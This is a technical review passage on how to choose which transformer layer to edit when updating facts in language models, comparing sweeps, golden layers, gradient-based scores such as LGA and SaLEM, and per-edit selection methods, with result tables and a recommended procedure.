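The easiest way to choose a layer is to copy it from an earlier study. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) took layer 17 of 48 for GPT-2 XL and layer 5 of 28 for GPT-J from Meng and colleagues, and layer 5 of 32 for Llama-2-7B from two later papers. Copying makes experiments comparable, but the copied layer may not be the best one. Yoon and colleagues tested the layers of Llama-2-7B and found that a lower layer did better than layer 5.

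Park and Jo also found that earlier defaults did not transfer reliably between their four models, so they ran a sweep for each one. They tried every block of four neighbouring layers on 500 CounterFact facts that they kept out of the final test. They ranked the blocks by edit success and by generalisation, then chose the block with the lowest sum of ranks. A block that ranks first on edit success and sixth on generalisation has a total of 7, so it loses to a block that ranks third on both. They left out locality because an edit that changes nothing has perfect locality, and the blocks with the highest locality tended to edit too weakly.

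The time a full sweep takes depends on the editing method. Testing 100 edits in each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers requires 4,800 edits. ROME takes about two seconds per edit in that model, so the edits would take less than three hours, plus the time to score them. Transformer-Patcher takes about three minutes per edit in GPT-J, so 100 edits in each of its 28 layers would take about 140 hours.

### One layer for every edit

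A sweep picks one layer for all edits, which would be a poor compromise if the best layer varied widely from fact to fact. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra measured how much edit success is lost by using a single layer. They used R-ROME, a more stable variant of ROME, to make each edit separately in every layer of three models. They then compared the average edit success when each edit used its own best layer with the average at the single layer that did best overall. They call a fixed layer golden if its average comes close to the average from using each edit's best layer.

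The table gives both averages in per cent, with the average for each edit's own best layer first. The edits in WikiBio are long biographical statements, and WikiRecent contains recent facts.

| Dataset | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA2-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 100.0 / 99.9 | 96.9 / 96.7 | 100.0 / 97.6 |
| CounterFact | 100.0 / 98.7 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| WikiRecent | 99.7 / 98.9 | 99.0 / 97.9 | 99.9 / 97.9 |
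| WikiBio | 89.0 / 82.6 | 100.0 / 99.1 | 93.0 / 85.4 |

A fifth dataset, WikiCounterfact, brought the number of comparisons to 15. The difference was statistically significant in nine, but most differences were small. The first figure in each cell uses the layer that turned out best for each edit, so no method that chooses one layer per edit could exceed it. On zsRE and CounterFact, such a method could therefore raise R-ROME's edit success by at most 2.4 points. Datta and colleagues did not make the same comparison for rephrased prompts, where there is more room for improvement.

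### Finding the layer on a tenth of the data

Datta and colleagues chose the layer using about 10% of each dataset and tested it on the rest, to check whether a small sample is enough to find it. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, edit success was within two points of that of the best fixed layer for the test data. The exception was zsRE in Gemma3-12B, where they chose layer 27 of 48 instead of layer 18 and edit success was 4.4 points lower.

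The layer chosen using the sample often differed from the best layer on the test data, but performed nearly as well. On WikiCounterfact in LLaMA2-7B, the chosen layer was 3 of 32, with 98.9% edit success, and the best was layer 12, with 99.2%. Across the five datasets, the best layers for edit success were 15 to 19 of 48 in GPT-2 XL (31–40% of the depth), 4 to 19 of 32 in LLaMA2-7B (13–59%) and 13 to 35 of 48 in Gemma3-12B (27–73%). Datta and colleagues conclude that golden layers depend on the model and hardly at all on the data. The GPT-2 XL results fit this well, but the results for the other two models are better described as many layers working about equally well.

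Choosing the layer on a different dataset changed edit success by an average of 1.8 points, but some layers did much worse on the new dataset. In LLaMA2-7B, editing the layer chosen on CounterFact gave 84.0% edit success on WikiBio, compared with 98.4% for the layer chosen on WikiBio.

The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of sample. The next table gives the best layer on zsRE for each measure and that layer's relative depth. Layer numbers start at 0.

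| Measure | GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | LLaMA2-7B (32 layers) | Gemma3-12B (48 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 19 (40%) | 10 (31%) | 18 (38%) |
| Generalisation | 17 (35%) | 6 (19%) | 40 (83%) |
| Locality | 47 (98%) | 3 (9%) | 11 (23%) |
| Questions needing one more reasoning step | 29 (60%) | 12 (38%) | 22 (46%) |
| Average of all four | 16 (33%) | 7 (22%) | 19 (40%) |

The layers with the highest edit success are at similar relative depths in the three models, but the layers that generalise best range from 19% to 83% depth. Gemma3-12B also generalised best at layer 40 on CounterFact, so the decline towards the top that He and colleagues found with ROME in GPT-J does not hold for every decoder. Layer 40 may generalise best because edits there affect many prompts indiscriminately. The average of all four measures was highest at layer 19, so layer 40 must do worse than layer 19 on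 at least one of the other measures.

The locality result for GPT-2 XL shows why Park and Jo left this measure out. A last-layer edit at the subject's name usually fails to change the intended answer, so it leaves unrelated answers unchanged too.

### Estimating the layer from gradients

Datta and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the golden layer without making any edits, called Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA). It uses gradients, which measure how quickly the loss on an answer changes as each weight changes. For each sampled edit, LGA computes one gradient for the old answer and one for the new answer, both in the unedited model. The score of layer L is

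score_L = the sum over sampled edits of g_L · g′_L

where g_L is the old answer's gradient for the feed-forward weights of layer L, and g′_L is the new answer's gradient for the same weights. The layer with the highest score is the estimate.

Mishra, Soliman and colleagues (2024) proposed an earlier gradient method, SaLEM, in *Correcting Language Model Outputs by Editing Salient Layers*. SaLEM uses only the new answer. It averages the absolute values of that answer's gradient over the weights in each layer and picks the layer with the highest average.

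Suppose a model has two layers with two weights each, and one edit changes "Seattle" to "Lisbon".

| Layer | Gradient for "Seattle" | Gradient for "Lisbon" | LGA score | SaLEM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 | (3 + 1)/2 = 2 |
| 2 of 2 | (4, 1) | (0, 5) | 4×0 + 1×5 = 5 | (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 |

LGA chooses layer 1, where both answers depend mainly on the same weight. SaLEM chooses layer 2, where the new answer's gradient is larger but the two answers depend mainly on different weights.

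Datta and colleagues justify the score by the size of the weight change that an edit needs. To a first approximation, the smallest change in layer L that lowers the new answer's loss by δ has length δ/‖g′_L‖. The score for one edit can't exceed ‖g_L‖·‖g′_L‖. If G is the largest ‖g_L‖ in any layer, it follows that

smallest change needed ≤ δG / score_L

A high score therefore guarantees that a fairly small change is enough, and small changes should disturb less of the model's other knowledge.

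This argument gives only an upper limit, and the layer with the lowest limit may not need the smallest change. In the example, with δ = 1, LGA chooses layer 1, which needs a change of length 1/√10, or about 0.32, while layer 2 needs only 0.20. If the aim were to find the smallest change, the length of the new answer's gradient would be enough to choose the layer, so the derivation does not explain why the old answer's gradient should help.

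On WikiBio, using only the length of the new answer's gradient lowered GPT-2 XL's combined score from 73.3 to 49.4 but made no difference in LLaMA2-7B or Gemma3-12B.

LGA also discards layers whose scores are unusually high or low, so the layer with the highest raw score can be rejected. Datta and colleagues set the cutoff at one interquartile range beyond the middle half of the scores for most experiments, but used half that distance for two other kinds of editing, so the cutoff is another setting to choose.

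### LGA compared with tracing, SaLEM and random layers

The table shows generalisation on rephrased zsRE questions after R-ROME edits, in per cent. The last column gives the best fixed layer found by testing every layer.

| Model | Random layers | Causal tracing | LGA | Best fixed layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2 | 74.7 | 81.5 | 88.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 81.2 | 88.6 | 89.9 | 91.8 |
| Gemma3-12B | 76.9 | 70.4 | 88.0 | 92.9 |

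LGA beat random selection and causal tracing in all three models, but the layers it chose generalised 2 to 7 points worse than the best ones. The random baseline is an average over only three layers, so a different draw could have changed it considerably. Causal tracing is a poor predictor of how well an edit to a single fact will work. It did much better than random selection in GPT-2 XL but worse in Gemma3-12B.

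In Gemma3-12B, LGA's layer scored about 18 points higher on generalisation than the layer chosen by tracing, but about 17 points lower on locality (77.4% against 94.2%). Averaging the measures hides this trade-off, and a user who needs to protect other facts might prefer the traced layer.

In GPT-2 XL, LGA beat tracing by an average of 1.9% and SaLEM by an average of 29.4% in the combined score, across several datasets and rank-one methods. SaLEM did especially badly on zsRE, with 69.1% edit success and 59.5% generalisation. On WikiRecent, however, its combined score was slightly higher than LGA's, at 70.7 compared with 70.0.

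SaLEM's poor results may partly reflect the editing method. Mishra and colleagues designed SaLEM for MEND, which converts gradients into weight changes, and it may not suit a rank-one edit at a subject's name in a decoder. They tested it on fact-checking with BERT, a 12-layer encoder. MEND achieved 99% edit success in the one layer that SaLEM chose, the same as in its usual three layers. When they applied three-layer MEND edits at different depths, edit success was 89% in layers 0–2 and 99% in layers 8–10 and 9–11.

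LGA's clearest advantage is speed. In GPT-2 XL it ran between about 30 and more than 60 times faster than a full sweep, because it needs only two gradients per sampled fact instead of an edit in each of the 48 layers. SaLEM was about as fast as LGA. Causal tracing was sometimes as slow as the full sweep, particularly on the long texts in WikiBio.

### Choosing a layer for each edit

Some methods choose the layer separately for each edit. *WilKE* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) first tested ROME, which uses a fixed default layer, by making 1,024 edits in a row in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. A few edits, including one that changed Spain's capital from Madrid to Valencia, caused abnormally large weight changes. For these facts, editing other layers required much smaller changes.

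Their method calculates the change that each layer would need and picks the layer with the lowest value of, in simplified form,

‖v* − Wk‖ / (‖W‖·‖k‖)

Here k is the layer's pattern of neuron activations, W is its second feed-forward matrix, and v* is the output that would produce the new answer. Suppose layer 5 needs an output change of length 12, with ‖W‖ = 8 and ‖k‖ = 3. Its score is 12/(8 × 3) = 0.5. If layer 9 needs a change of length 15, with ‖W‖ = 10 and ‖k‖ = 6, its score is 15/(10 × 6) = 0.25, so the method chooses layer 9. Because layer 9 has larger activations, it needs a smaller weight change relative to the size of its weights.

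After 1,024 edits in GPT-J, generalisation was 50.6% with WilKE and 20.7% with ROME, but locality was only 7.4% with WilKE. In GPT-2 XL, MEMIT with its usual fixed layers scored higher than WilKE on generalisation (55.1% to 51.0%) and locality (35.0% to 12.7%), though it kept fewer of the earliest edits. The default layer may not be the main cause of the abnormal changes, because later work traced some of ROME's failures to its use of two inconsistent versions of the key. R-ROME corrects this without changing the layer.

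Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, reuse this activation-based rule and also edit the two neighbouring layers. In Llama-3-8B, editing the chosen layer alone worked better than editing ROME's default layer, and editing all three layers worked best. The default layer was not selected by a sweep, so this comparison does not show that choosing a layer for each edit can beat a golden layer.

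*HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to choose half of the candidate layers for each edit and another to calculate the weight changes. The first network's reward is the result of editing the chosen layers minus the result of editing all the candidates. The table compares this method with other choices of layers after 8,000 consecutive zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B. Scores are in per cent.

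| Layers edited | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality | First edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates (an earlier method, RLEdit) | 81.4 | 79.5 | 42.7 | 70.7 |
| Random half, in training and editing | 80.1 | 78.3 | 33.6 | 68.0 |
| Half chosen for each edit | 82.1 | 80.0 | 48.4 | 75.2 |

Choosing the layers improved locality and helped the model keep earlier edits, but it barely affected generalisation. The network selected layer 13 for more than 88% of 2,000 facts, which fits the idea of a golden layer. It tended to choose layers 20 and 24 for facts about music and layers 14 and 15 for facts about disease, but this result comes from only 32 examples. The music examples all ask about someone's voice type and the disease examples about a cause of death, so the network may have responded to the form of the question rather than its topic. A useful further test would compare choosing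 layers separately for each fact with always editing the layers that the network chooses most often.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that choosing layers for each input gave the highest edit success in its multimodal experiments, at 96.0%, compared with 94.8% for the last three layers. However, choosing layers for each input generalised less well to ordinary rephrasings.

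### Where a golden layer may not apply

Datta and colleagues defined golden layers by edit success and tested them with ROME and two closely related methods. Edit success predicts generalisation poorly, as ROME's results in the upper layers of GPT-J showed.

LGA's score also depends only on the model and the two answers, not on the editing method or the token at which the edit acts. It would therefore select the same layer of GPT-2 XL for ROME and RETS, although ROME generalised best at layer 18 of 48 and Liu and colleagues chose layer 36 for RETS. Gradients can help identify layers to test, but those layers still need to be tested with the intended kind of edit.

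### A procedure for a new model

1. **Fix the kind of edit and the token.** Decide how many edits the model will receive, too, since the best layer in BERT moved from the last to the first as the number of changed facts grew.

2. **Sweep on a sample.** Start with every third or fourth layer across the whole model, because fine-tuning can have both an early and a late peak, and then test the layers around the best results. Adjust settings such as a match radius or steering strength separately at each layer. If editing is slow, LGA can help to shorten the list. With 100 edits and generalisation near 80%, the standard error is 4 points, so small differences between layers mean little. With 500 edits it is 1.8 points.

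3. **Score paraphrases and locality separately.** Reject layers where too many edits fail. Among the rest, choose the one with the best generalisation that still meets a locality limit set in advance. The locality prompts should include close neighbours of the edited facts, and the paraphrases should vary in more than a few words.

4. **Confirm the choice on unseen edits.** Make them in the same number and order as in the planned use. In Gemma3-12B, LGA's layer had 95.4% edit success on single zsRE edits but only 48.9% after ten edits in a row, while the layer chosen by causal tracing had 65.0%. Ten edits are too few to rank the two layers, but the drop is large enough to show that a test on single edits can miss a serious problem.
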